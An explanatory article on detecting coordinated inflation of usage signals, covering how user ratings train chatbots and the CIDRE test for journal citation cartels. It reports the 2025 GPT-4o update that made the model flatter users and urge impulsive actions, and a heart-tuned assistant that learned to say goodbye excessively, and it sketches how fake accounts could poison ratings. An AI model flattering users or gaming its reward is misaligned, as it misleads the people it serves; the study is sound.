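# Detecting coordinated inflation of citations, downloads and the user ratings that train AI systems

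## What is being counted, and how user ratings reach a model

A usage signal is a count of what people did with an item, such as citing a paper, downloading a file or rating a chatbot's answer, which others treat as evidence of the item's worth. In coordinated inflation, several people or accounts act on a common plan to raise that count, so that it overstates independent interest. The problem is old in scholarly publishing, where hiring committees and funders look at citation counts, and where some groups of journals or authors (citation cartels) cite one another to raise them. It is newer in artificial intelligence, where companies now train chatbots partly on user ratings, so an inflated count could change the product itself as well as its reputation.

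The best-known citation count is the journal impact factor. A journal's impact factor for 2025 is the number of citations made in 2025 to papers it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of those papers that are research articles or reviews. A journal with 300 such citations and 100 such articles and reviews has an impact factor of 3.0, and 60 more citations from a friendly journal would raise it to 3.6. Citations to older papers don't count, so anyone who wants to raise the 2025 figure has to add citations to papers from 2023 and 2024.

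Download counts come from server logs. Each time a person or program requests a file, the server records the request, usually with the time and the requester's network address. The publisher then adds up the requests its rules allow, though the log can't prove that anyone read the file.

A user rating is a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, a user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and ranks them (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*). Coding tools collect similar feedback when a programmer accepts or rejects a suggested edit.

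These signals differ in who can inspect them and how easily they can be traced to a person. A citation appears in a public document under its author's name, and anyone with a citation database can look for odd patterns. The publisher keeps the download log. A rating of a commercial chatbot comes from an account that may carry no real name, and usually only the company can see the rating.

### Four ways for a count to rise

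A paper can gain 500 downloads in a week for several reasons. A newspaper may have covered it, leading 500 curious people to download a copy, which is real popularity. A search engine's crawler may have requested the file 500 times while re-indexing the site, with no intent to deceive. The author may have clicked the link 500 times because they like watching the number rise. Or the author may have paid a service that controls 500 accounts to download the paper once from each. Only the last case is coordinated inflation, and it also looks the most like real popularity, because no single account did anything unusual. When one party controls many accounts that pass as independent people, they are called fake accounts, or Sybil accounts in the computer science literature.

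To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs a null model, which is a statistical description of the count expected without manipulation. CIDRE, a test for journals that trade citations, starts from a null model, and a crude one is easy to build for ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's AI assistant left a heart emoji on about 0.1% of its messages. If every message had the same chance of a heart, 10,000 messages would receive about 10 hearts, and chance alone would rarely push the total past 20.

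Messages do not all have the same chance of receiving a heart. Hearts cluster in emotional conversations and at the end of chats, and in Meta's training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. So 10,000 honest goodbyes might collect about 20 hearts. Under the crude null model, which assumes equal chances, a total that high would occur only about three times in a thousand, so a test built on that model would flag these messages. An honest journal, reader or account that a test flags as manipulating is a false positive. The usual remedy is a null model that accounts for how honest people behave, including their tendency to give more hearts to goodbyes.

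Measuring how often a test makes such mistakes requires ground truth, which means cases that an independent source shows to be manipulated or honest. For example, an invoice could show that someone bought 500 downloads, or researchers could create a set of fake accounts themselves. Without ground truth, a test can identify unusual patterns, but researchers can't tell how often those patterns result from manipulation.

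### From a click to a changed model

A language model first learns by predicting text from a very large collection. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's engineers then train the model further on examples of ideal answers. Next, they have it answer prompts, score the answers using several reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. User ratings can supply one of those signals. Training a model towards the kind of answer people rated higher is called preference tuning.

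Users cannot rate every trial answer, so engineers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the ratings would be. Han and colleagues describe this process in unusual detail, from the heart emoji to the tuned chatbot. They first checked that hearts were worth optimising. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages given a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. They then assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the assistant's answer, and a label of 1 (heart) or 0 (no heart). Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of hearts in this set to 10%. They trained a fairly small language model on these examples to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart.

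That makes 100,000 hearts to represent the taste of everyone who uses the product. A thousand planted hearts would be 1% of them if all were included in the sample. This hypothetical example gives a sense of scale, but no one has reported such an event.

The Meta team next used the reward model to tune a larger model. The larger model wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the best score, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the heart model had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3, but the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%. The larger gain in hearts is small in absolute terms, from 0.1% of messages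 to about 0.128%.

The tuned model also learned to say goodbye more often, with the share of its messages containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly tuned version. That version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. All users of a version share one set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so what the model learns from ratings also affects its conversations with people who never rated anything.

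When the ratings are choices between two answers, the reward model usually learns to score each answer so that the difference between the scores predicts the choice. In the standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model), the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%.

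Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It takes each pair of answers and asks how much more likely the model in training is to write the preferred answer than the original model was, then does the same for the rejected answer. Writing those two ratios of probabilities as R(preferred) and R(rejected), training minimises

−log σ( β [ log R(preferred) − log R(rejected) ] ),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula and β sets how firmly training holds the model near its starting point. In practice this means that each choice directly raises the probability of one answer at the expense of the other. No separate reward model exists for anyone to inspect, so a check for manipulated ratings has to look at the pairs themselves or at the finished model.

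Engineers can also turn a user's action directly into a reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they did this at Cursor, a code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to show suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted.

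Suppose honest programmers accept a poor suggestion 20% of the time, so the model should learn to withhold it. If fake accounts always accepted it, they would need to make up just over 6% of the accounts that saw it to lift the overall acceptance rate above the 25% threshold. Cursor's real reward was more complicated, and the fake accounts would have to recreate the coding situations in which the suggestion appears, so 6% is not a reliable estimate of what a real attack would require. Experiments that deliberately poison ratings give better estimates. The arithmetic does show that a small minority of fake accounts can be enough when the honest acceptance rate is already near the threshold.

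### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have shaped a widely used model comes from an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, unintentionally made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

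In its account of 2 May, OpenAI disclosed that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part", and it believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that this had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish the weight given to the ratings signal, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the change it caused.

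The ratings also influenced the decision to release the model. Before a release, OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small share of users and compares it with the current one on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These results were favourable. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy, and it went with the user results. Meta's team likewise proposes using predicted hearts to decide which models to release. Inflated ratings could therefore distort both a model's training and the test meant to catch a bad model before release.

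OpenAI's explanation involves ordinary users who liked being agreed with, not coordinated ratings, although the company does not state that it looked for organised rating and found none. The episode is therefore good evidence that ratings can help move a deployed model in an unwanted direction, but not that anyone has done this on purpose. Such a shift can also affect many people. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, with a single default personality.

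Independent users can also mislead a model with their feedback, and a filter that removed every fake account would not remove that feedback. Liu and colleagues studied feedback that people type into the chat ("Great job!") and found that users tended to praise models for going along with improper requests. In Chatbot Arena conversations, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to persuade the model to ignore its safety rules.

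### What companies do with ratings in 2026

AI companies now routinely train on user data. According to James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all collect conversations to improve their responses. Ratings often fall under separate, looser rules. A ChatGPT user can opt out of training, but if they then click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may still train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company keeps a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. OpenAI excludes business customers' data by default, while Anthropic reserves the right to train on feedback from its commercial products too.

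Coding tools learn from what programmers do as well as from their ratings. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used data from individual subscribers to its Copilot assistant for training unless they opt out. The data may include suggestions they accepted or modified and their thumbs ratings. Cursor's Tab model handled over 400 million requests a day, and the team needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses into rewards for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, and shipping an improved version as often as every five hours. They ran tests on each version before releasing it, but a five-hour cycle leaves little time to notice that a group of accounts has started behaving alike.

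Some ratings come from contractors rather than users. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, then rate and critique a set of candidate answers. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review. Contractors are a much harder group to infiltrate with fake accounts, because an employer knows who they are and can compare their scores. OpenAI has not disclosed how much it relies on contractors and how much on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

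User ratings may also be scarcer than the size of these products suggests. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study with eBay, found that current feedback tools are often hard to discover and unclearly worded. With fewer honest ratings, the same number of dishonest ones would have more influence.

European law requires AI providers to publish a summary of their training content, but not to disclose how they use ratings. The official template covers whether they trained on user interactions, with which services and in which media, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers no for interactions with the model itself, which went on the EU market the day after the summary's date, and yes for other products such as ChatGPT and Codex. It does not mention ratings. Maynard's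 *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* points out that the template covers whether a provider used a source but not how much, and that nobody audits the answers. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gave OpenAI's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub likewise give no figures for how much training data comes from ratings or how heavily ratings are weighted, and they describe no screening for coordinated accounts. Meta's researchers disclose more. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", yet they applied no major filtering to it. They had tried removing examples that taught the reward model to penalise proper refusals, saw little benefit, and relied on the safety reward to compensate. That reward can mark down a harmful answer, but it does not detect whether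 an answer's hearts came from different people.

Anthropic says it separates feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine the feedback with that user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but any check for accounts that rate alike would have to happen before the separation or work without account identities.

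## Journals that trade citations and the CIDRE test

Because citations are public, journals are a good place to see how a test for coordinated inflation works and where it goes wrong.

In a suspicious group of journals, donors give excess citations and recipients receive them. A journal can be both, as when two journals trade citations.

Clarivate, a data company, publishes impact factors every June in its Journal Citation Reports. It suspends journals whose citations look abnormal by withholding their impact factors, and it keeps part of its method private. CIDRE (Citation Donors and Recipients) is an open alternative with published formulas and code. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021) introduced it in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* and checked it against the journals that Clarivate had suspended. The value of that check depends on what a suspension means.

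### How Clarivate suspends a journal

A suspended journal loses its impact factor for a year. It stays in Clarivate's citation database, Web of Science, but Clarivate may also review whether it still belongs there, according to the company's *Journal Citation Reports reference guide* (2026). Losing the impact factor can hurt both the journal and the people who publish in it, because many institutions treat the number as a sign of quality (Retraction Watch, 2025).

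Clarivate suspends journals for self-citation, when a journal cites its own recent papers unusually often. It also suspends them for citation stacking, when a donor cites a recipient unusually often and mostly in the two years that count towards the impact factor. To find stacking, it looks at:

- the donor's share of all the citations the recipient receives
- the donor's share of the citations that count towards the recipient's impact factor
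- how heavily the donor's citations to the recipient fall in the two-year window
- individual items in the donor journal that are not scholarly or that cite the recipient almost exclusively.

Clarivate compares these figures with what is normal in the journal's subject, but the guide gives no cutoffs. New journals are exempt from suspension for citation stacking because all their papers are recent, so citations to them naturally fall in the window.

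Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 20 journals, 16 for self-citation and four for stacking. The four form two pairs, and Clarivate suspended both the donor and the recipient in each. *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* supplied 17% of the citations behind the impact factor of *Chemical Methodologies*, and 87% of its citations to that journal fell in the two-year window. *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the citations behind the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, with 83% in the window. Without that 31%, an impact factor of 3.0 would fall to about 2.1.

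Self-citation percentages were much higher, with between 49% and 92% of the citations behind those 16 impact factors coming from the journal itself. Authors often have good reasons to cite earlier papers in the same journal, which is presumably why 17% of citations coming from one other journal can be more suspicious than 30% coming from the journal itself.

When Clarivate suspends a journal, it is in effect judging that citations have distorted the impact factor, which it can do without knowing whether editors agreed to trade citations. A Clarivate spokesperson told Retraction Watch (2024) that the company does not presume a motive or accuse the journals of wrongdoing. Publishers can appeal, but only with data.

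Kojaku and colleagues counted 227 journals that JCR had suspended since 2007. Of these, 173 had cited themselves too much and 55 belonged to pairs with excessive citation between them. One journal was in both groups. Some of the 55 journals belonged to more than one pair, so together they formed 46 donor–recipient pairs.

Clarivate suspended 33 journals for self-citation in 2020. It suspended 10 for self-citation or stacking in 2021, 3 in 2022, 4 in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. The number rose in 2024 partly because Clarivate added 7,200 journals to JCR that year. In the 2026 release, 8 of 22,643 journals, or about one in 2,800, lost their impact factors (Delgado, 2026, *Edición de 2026 del Journal Citation Reports*). The totals alone don't show whether few journals trade citations heavily or Clarivate acts only on extreme cases.

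### Why a close-knit group is not enough

In *The Emergence of a Citation Cartel* (2012), on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, Phil Davis described an early case involving four biomedical journals. In one review article in *Medical Science Monitor*, 445 of the 490 references were to papers that *Cell Transplantation* had published in the two years that counted toward its impact factor. Kojaku and colleagues report that this article and one in another journal raised *Cell Transplantation*'s impact factor by 25%. A check for self-citation would have missed both articles, since neither appeared in *Cell Transplantation*.

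*Toward the Discovery of Citation Cartels in Citation Networks* (Fister, Fister and Perc, 2016) proposed one of the first algorithms for finding citation cartels. The algorithm looks for groups whose members cite one another much more than they cite others who work on the same subject.

The last part of that definition is the difficult one. Crystallographers mostly cite crystallography journals because other crystallographers publish there. Software that looks only for densely connected journals will therefore find research fields, and it can miss a cartel inside a field because of the honest citations around it. A better test must estimate how often two particular journals would cite each other anyway, given their fields and sizes, as CIDRE does.

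### How CIDRE finds excessive citations

CIDRE builds a separate citation network for each year, with each journal as a point. The link from journal i to journal j has a weight, W, equal to the number of times that papers published in i that year cited papers published in j during the previous two years. The impact factor uses the same two-year window.

The null model, a degree-corrected stochastic block model, sorts journals into blocks that roughly match research fields. A statistical procedure finds these blocks from the combined citations for 2000 to 2019, without anyone labeling the fields by hand. The model assumes that each journal gives and receives its usual number of citations on average, and that each block cites each other block at its usual rate, with no additional tendency for one journal to cite another.

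In that world, the expected number of citations from i to j is

λ = s_out(i) · s_in(j) · Λ / (S_out · S_in).

Here s_out(i) is the number of citations that i gives to all journals, and s_in(j) is the number that j receives from all journals. S_out is the number that i's block gives, S_in is the number that j's block receives, and Λ is the number from i's block to j's block. All these totals come from the year under test, because citation volume grows over time and an average over two decades would make recent years look suspicious.

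Suppose journal i gives 2,000 citations and journal j receives 1,000. Both belong to a field that gives and receives 100,000 citations, of which 80,000 stay inside the field. Journal i gives 2% of the field's outgoing citations, and j receives 1% of its incoming ones. If citations inside the field were distributed in proportion to these shares, i would give j 80,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 16 citations.

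Real counts vary around the expected number. CIDRE assumes that they follow a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many independent events happen when the average rate is known. The p-value is the probability of seeing W or more citations under that assumption:

p = 1 − Σ λ^w e^(−λ) / w!, summed over w from 0 to W − 1.

An honest pair of journals with an expected count of 16 citations has about a 9% chance of reaching 22 or more, so 22 citations are unremarkable.

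CIDRE raises any λ below 1 to 1 so that a single citation between journals that rarely cite each other doesn't look suspicious. If λ were 0.01, that citation would have a p-value of about 0.01. Raising λ to 1 makes the p-value 0.63.

Testing many links can also produce many false positives. In a hypothetical network of a million links between honest journals, a plain p-value cutoff of 0.01 could flag about 10,000 links by chance. CIDRE tightens the cutoff with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the M links from the smallest p-value to the largest, then finds the last rank ℓ at which the p-value is at most 0.01 × ℓ / M. Every link up to that rank counts as significant.

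If 50,000 of the million links passed, for example, the cutoff would be p = 0.0005. In the field above, 32 citations (p about 0.0003) would pass and 31 (p about 0.0006) would not. Under the method's assumptions, an average of no more than about 1% of the links that pass do so by chance.

To treat a link as excessive, CIDRE also requires that more than half of all citations from i to j go to papers from the previous two years. This avoids flagging a journal that cites another heavily for its classic papers, since citations to those papers do not count toward the current impact factor.

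The null model's totals come from data that may already contain traded citations, which raise the expected count. The effect is small for two journals in a large field. A large group that traded for many years could in principle make its trading look normal, and the model might even assign it its own block.

### From excessive links to a flagged group

An excessive link is not yet a flag. CIDRE next asks how much each journal depends on excessive links within a group. It calculates two scores, both between 0 and 1:

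- donor score = citations the journal gives to the rest of the group over excessive links, divided by all the citations it gives
- recipient score = citations the journal gets from the rest of the group over excessive links, divided by all the citations it gets.

The scores include every citation on an excessive link, even those the null model predicts. If a link has 200 citations and the null model predicts 16, the scores include all 200, not just the 184 above the prediction.

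At the start, the group contains every journal in the network. CIDRE removes any journal whose donor and recipient scores are both below a threshold, θ, which Kojaku and colleagues set at 0.15. Removing a journal can lower its partners' scores, so CIDRE recalculates the scores and repeats the step until there are no more journals to remove. The remaining journals form separate clusters, and excessive links connect the journals within each one. CIDRE discards clusters with fewer than 50 citations between their members and flags the rest.

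The table shows the results of these steps for the example at three levels of citation. The results hold if i and j have no other excessive links, their totals stay at 2,000 and 1,000, and most of i's citations to j go to recent papers.

| Citations from i to j | p-value | i's donor score | j's recipient score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 0.09 | 0 | 0 | The link is unremarkable |
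| 200 | almost 0 | 0.10 | 0.20, then 0 after i's removal | The link is excessive, but CIDRE removes both journals |
| 300 | almost 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | CIDRE flags the pair |

In the middle row, journal j gets a fifth of its counted citations from journal i, more than twelve times the expected number, yet CIDRE does not flag the pair. Journal i is large enough that 200 citations are only a tenth of what it gives, so CIDRE removes it from the group. Journal j then has no donor left in the group, and its score drops from 0.20 to zero. At 300 citations, i's score equals the threshold of 0.15, and i stays because CIDRE removes only journals that fall below the threshold.

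Clarivate's published criteria for stacking don't include the donor's share of outgoing citations, so the pair with 200 citations could attract Clarivate's attention. The 17% that *Chemical Methodologies* received from its donor was a smaller share than j's 20%.

A group could also escape CIDRE by spreading its citations across several donors. If five donors the size of i each gave j 60 citations, all five links would be far above the expected 16, and together they would supply 30% of j's citations. But each donor's score would be only 0.03, so if none of them received excess citations itself, CIDRE would remove all five and then j. The same 300 citations from a single donor would have led to a flag. CIDRE is good at finding small groups that depend heavily on one another's citations, but much weaker against many large donors that each contribute a little.

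### What CIDRE found

Kojaku and colleagues ran CIDRE on a January 2020 copy of Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of about 232 million papers from 48,821 journals. The test flagged 184 groups of journals for 2010 to 2019, averaging four journals each. It examines each year separately, so some of the 184 groups appear to be the same journals flagged again. For example, it flagged two engineering journals five years in a row.

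The team used the 46 journal pairs that JCR had suspended as ground truth, and merged pairs that shared a journal into 22 groups. They counted a suspended group as found if it included at least two journals from a group that CIDRE had flagged, and at least half of that flagged group's journals. CIDRE found 12 of the 22 suspended groups, 10 of them before JCR reported them. The team dated each suspension to the year before it happened, when the suspicious citations appeared, so CIDRE's head start is not just the time it takes to publish a list.

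CIDRE flagged seven groups in multiple years before their suspension. It flagged none of them more than a year after suspension, which suggests that losing an impact factor changes behaviour.

Ordinary community detection, which looks for densely connected groups, did far worse. Kojaku and colleagues tried three standard algorithms on the same networks. These produced at least three times as many groups as CIDRE, and none matched a suspended group. To check whether the suspended groups were simply too small to detect, the team reran two of the algorithms with settings that forced groups of about three to five journals, but still found no match. In the best case, suspended journals made up less than 9% of a detected group. This is strong evidence that CIDRE performs better mainly because it subtracts the normal citation traffic within a field.

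Finding 12 of 22 groups is a useful result, but 22 groups are too few to estimate CIDRE's detection rate precisely. The choice of threshold may also make the result look better than it should. Kojaku and colleagues chose 0.15 because every recipient that JCR had suspended for stacking got at least 15% of its citations from donors. This allows a fair comparison with JCR, but it means that they evaluated CIDRE on the same suspended journals they had used to help set its threshold.

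The comparison also can't show how often CIDRE flags honest journals, because Clarivate has never certified the remaining journals as honest, and it doesn't claim that the suspended ones were dishonest. It suspended them because they were extreme by a different test, whose rules are partly secret.

The ten groups that CIDRE missed generally had far fewer citations between their members in the data. In three of them, the donors that JCR had identified gave no citations to the rest of the group. The likely cause is the database, Microsoft Academic Graph, which used machine learning to read papers and their references and sometimes failed, particularly with retracted papers.

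CIDRE at first missed the cartel that Davis described because the database did not include two articles. The cartel's journals had lost their impact factors over these articles, which the publishers later retracted. When Kojaku and colleagues added the articles and ran the test again, CIDRE found the cartel.

Since 2025, Clarivate has left citations to and from retracted papers out of the impact factor, as Retraction Watch reported in *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*. The policy cancels whatever a recipient gained from articles like those two, once a journal has retracted them. But investigators still need the original records to find the donors or to test a new detection method on known cases.

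### What a flag means

Kojaku and colleagues examined the 159 groups that CIDRE flagged but JCR had not suspended. In 93 groups, more than a fifth of the citations within the group came from a single paper or a single author. In another 19, more than a fifth went to a single paper or author. Of the rest, 26 had journals with at least one editor in common, and 21 met none of these criteria. The team applied the criteria in order, so a group with both a dominant author and shared editors counts only under the author criterion.

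More than half of the flags lead to one prolific source of citations rather than a secret agreement between editorial boards. The Poisson assumption helps to explain this. It treats citations as independent events, but a review article can add a hundred at once, which makes an ordinary batch look extremely unlikely.

Such a batch can be innocent. In 2016 CIDRE flagged the *Keats-Shelley Journal* as the donor in a group of eight literature journals. All of its citations to the other seven came from one 42-page article, "Annual Bibliography for 2015", in which 40 pages were a list of references. The journal had published similar bibliographies in earlier years. A list of recent scholarship cites recent papers, so 110 of the 119 citations fell in the two-year window.

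The bibliography seems unlikely to have been part of a plot, but without it the recipient journals' impact factors would have been at least 57% lower. The flag is almost certainly a false positive for a citation cartel, though it correctly indicates that the impact factors overstated how much scholars were using these journals. That is useful to someone deciding whether to trust the impact factors, but punishing an editor would require much more evidence.

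Two anthropology review articles had a similar effect in 2018. Together they made 233 citations to journals in a group of 17, and all but three of those citations counted towards impact factors. Removing the citations would have cut the impact factors of four of the journals by more than 26%.

Required citations are harder to judge. In 2017 CIDRE flagged a group of four crystallography journals. Two of them, *IUCrData* and *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, had cited a single paper in *Acta Crystallographica Section C* 594 times. The paper describes SHELXL, a program crystallographers commonly use, and both journals required authors who used the program to cite the paper. These citations made up 94% of those *Section C* received from the two journals, and its impact factor would have been 22% lower without them. Crediting the software behind a result is normal scientific practice, so most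 people would probably call this a false positive too.

CIDRE flagged three surgery journals in the 2019 data. *Annals of Medicine and Surgery* and the *International Journal of Surgery Case Reports* gave 592 citations to the *International Journal of Surgery*. Of these, 483 (82%) went to one paper, the SCARE guideline on how to report surgical cases. The two donor journals made citing it a condition of submission. Without the donors' citations, the recipient's impact factor would have been 20% lower.

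On those numbers the crystallography journals look slightly worse. No threshold based on them could flag the surgery journals and clear the crystallographers.

The reasons for suspicion lie outside the citation counts. The SCARE paper's author was managing and executive editor of both the recipient journal and one of the donors, which had 79 editors in common. The donors had earlier asked authors to cite the guideline's 2016 version. The timing of the 2018 version adds to the suspicion, because it entered the two-year window just as the 2016 version left it.

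Clarivate reported no stacking in the 2019 data, and the impact factor of the *International Journal of Surgery* kept rising. It peaked at 15.3 in 2022, close to the 16.9 of *JAMA Surgery*, the top journal in the field. Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire* (2026) examined the rise. Lokman Meho, a bibliometrician who helped with the analysis, found that three guideline papers collected 1,185 citations in 2022, which added 3.4 points to the impact factor. Two heavily cited reviews on COVID-19 added about five points, more than the required citations did.

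The investigation also found that in 2022 Riaz Agha, who founded and edited the journals, told a researcher in Indonesia that a case report needed to cite Agha's guideline, and the researcher added the reference. A citation test could not have revealed this exchange. The journals stated the requirement openly in their instructions to authors. Agha did not respond to Retraction Watch's requests for comment.

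Experts disagree about how bad this is. Meho objects to requiring a citation regardless of its relevance, because this predictably inflates citation counts. Mario Malički, who works on research reproducibility at Stanford, supports broad requirements to cite reporting guidelines, though he thinks it very likely that some journals gain prestige this way. He points out that rankings could easily exclude such citations. This would be a form of discounting, which means accepting an action but giving it little or no weight in the count. Discounting doesn't require proof of bad intent.

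A week after the investigation appeared in March 2026, Clarivate paused Web of Science coverage of new papers from this collection of surgery journals, as Retraction Watch later learned. By April the publisher, Wolters Kluwer, had dropped some of the citation requirements, according to Retraction Watch (2026). CIDRE had picked out these journals in a paper published almost five years before the investigation.

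By then many of the citations were already going to a new recipient. Agha started another publishing company in 2024 and now publishes his guidelines there. The 2025 edition of SCARE has more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar. Almost all of them come from the journals he founded earlier, and suspending the old recipient would not affect these citations.

The published evidence leaves questions about other flagged groups unanswered. In 2014, about a third of the papers behind the citations in a group of five engineering journals came from one author. That author had cited their own work 313 times across the five journals and sat on the editorial board of one. In 2019, a mathematics journal published 52 papers that cited recent work in another journal with the same editor-in-chief. Of the 126 people who wrote those papers, 107 had never cited the second journal before.

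That sudden change, which a total would not show, looks like pressure from an editor. But some of the 107 may have been new researchers with few earlier papers in which to cite anything. Emails or interviews with the authors would settle the question much better than another statistical test.

In a few cases, close inspection found no explanation. *Laser Physics* gave 987 citations to *Laser Physics Letters* in 2010 and 1,984 in 2011, and CIDRE flagged the pair because the number had doubled. No single paper or author gave or received more than 8% of the citations between the two journals.

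Kojaku and colleagues do not call groups cartel candidates on the basis of a flag alone, and they warn against using CIDRE for automated decisions or in place of expert judgement. Journals may cite each other heavily because their authors work in the same region, because colleagues return favours, or because editors prefer certain topics. A null model based only on field and size does not directly account for these reasons.

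To count shared editors, the team found web pages listing the editors of 525 of the 641 journals in the 184 groups. Software extracted the names, and Kojaku checked the results by hand. The team counted only exact matches, so it could have missed editors whose names were spelled in two ways, and the true number of shared editors is probably higher.

The same work would be far harder for a network of individual authors, which can be much larger. It would also be far harder for ratings on shopping sites and social media, where Kojaku and colleagues suggest that CIDRE could also detect manipulation. For large networks, they advise raising θ step by step and starting with the groups that survive longest. This puts the most tightly connected groups first, although an annual bibliography could easily be among them.

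## Bought citations and tests that read the citing text

CIDRE compares journals that have been publishing for years, mostly for ordinary reasons. A citation seller can instead write papers solely to carry references and list invented authors on them. These papers and their supposed authors have no earlier record for a test to compare them with.

### A fictional researcher buys 50 citations

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that citations are for sale by buying 50 of them. Their preprint, *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, describes the purchase step by step. *Scientific Reports* published the study in 2025 as *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*.

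The team chose Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic papers, because evaluators rely on it. In their survey of faculty at leading universities, most respondents considered citation counts when judging candidates, and over 60% of those got the counts from Google Scholar. Only 574 of the more than 30,000 people surveyed replied, so the percentages are rough.

The researchers invented a scientist at a fictitious university and had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news under that name, citing only one another. Three sites that host papers without peer review (ResearchGate, OSF and Authorea) accepted them. Google Scholar then credited the scientist with 380 citations, making the scientist the 36th most cited in the field of "Fake News". Authorea deleted the papers two weeks later, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations.

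The team then bought citations from a website selling an "H-index & Citations Booster", which it had found through a ResearchGate account full of papers citing one suspicious author. (An author's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each.) Over WhatsApp, the vendor offered 50 citations for $300 or 100 for $500. The team paid $300 and supplied ten of the fake-news papers. All 50 citations arrived in five new papers, four of which appeared 33 days after the purchase and the fifth after 40 days.

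Those four papers appeared next to each other in a special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. The five papers also seemed to contain citations for other customers, since three of them cited the same 23 works by another author. In two of the five, the text mentioned none of the entries in the reference list, and in the other three it left out 69% to 90% of them.

The order provides unusually good ground truth because the buyers know exactly which citations they paid for, but one order from one vendor can't show how common the trade is. Publishers see it growing. According to *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, a 2026 post from the publishers' association ALPSP, companies that used to sell whole papers increasingly offer citations in packages of 10, 25 or 50.

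The free part of the trick is much older. In *One of the Great Stars in the Scientific Firmament*, the computer scientist Cyril Labbé explains how he invented an author called Ike Antkare in 2010. He used SCIgen, a program that strings together computer science jargon, to generate 100 papers that each cited the whole set. Google Scholar indexed a paper only if it cited something already indexed, so Labbé added one more document that cited real papers and had the other 100 cite that document. Antkare reached an h-index of 94, ahead of Einstein's 84. In 2025, Richardson complained in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* that the platform still appeared to have done nothing about the problem.

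### Picking out suspicious profiles

Ibrahim's team also searched for real people who might be customers. From 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles, they selected 1,016 authors who had at least 200 citations and ten publications, and whose citations had risen tenfold in one year. That rise also had to make up at least a quarter of the author's total citations. A paper rarely cites more than three works by the same author, so the team checked by hand the 114 authors who had received at least 18 citations from a single paper. They picked five of the worst cases, ignoring self-citation, and matched each with an author of similar field, career length and output.

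The suspicious authors' citations had jumped in a single year, while the matched authors' had climbed gradually. Scopus, a database that selects the journals it covers, lacked 96% of the suspicious authors' citations from their peak year, compared with 43% for the matched authors. The papers that cited a suspicious author most also tended to cite the same works as each other, and in one case ten papers all cited the same 45 works. In 18 of the 50 citing papers the team examined for the five authors, the references to the author appeared only in the bibliography.

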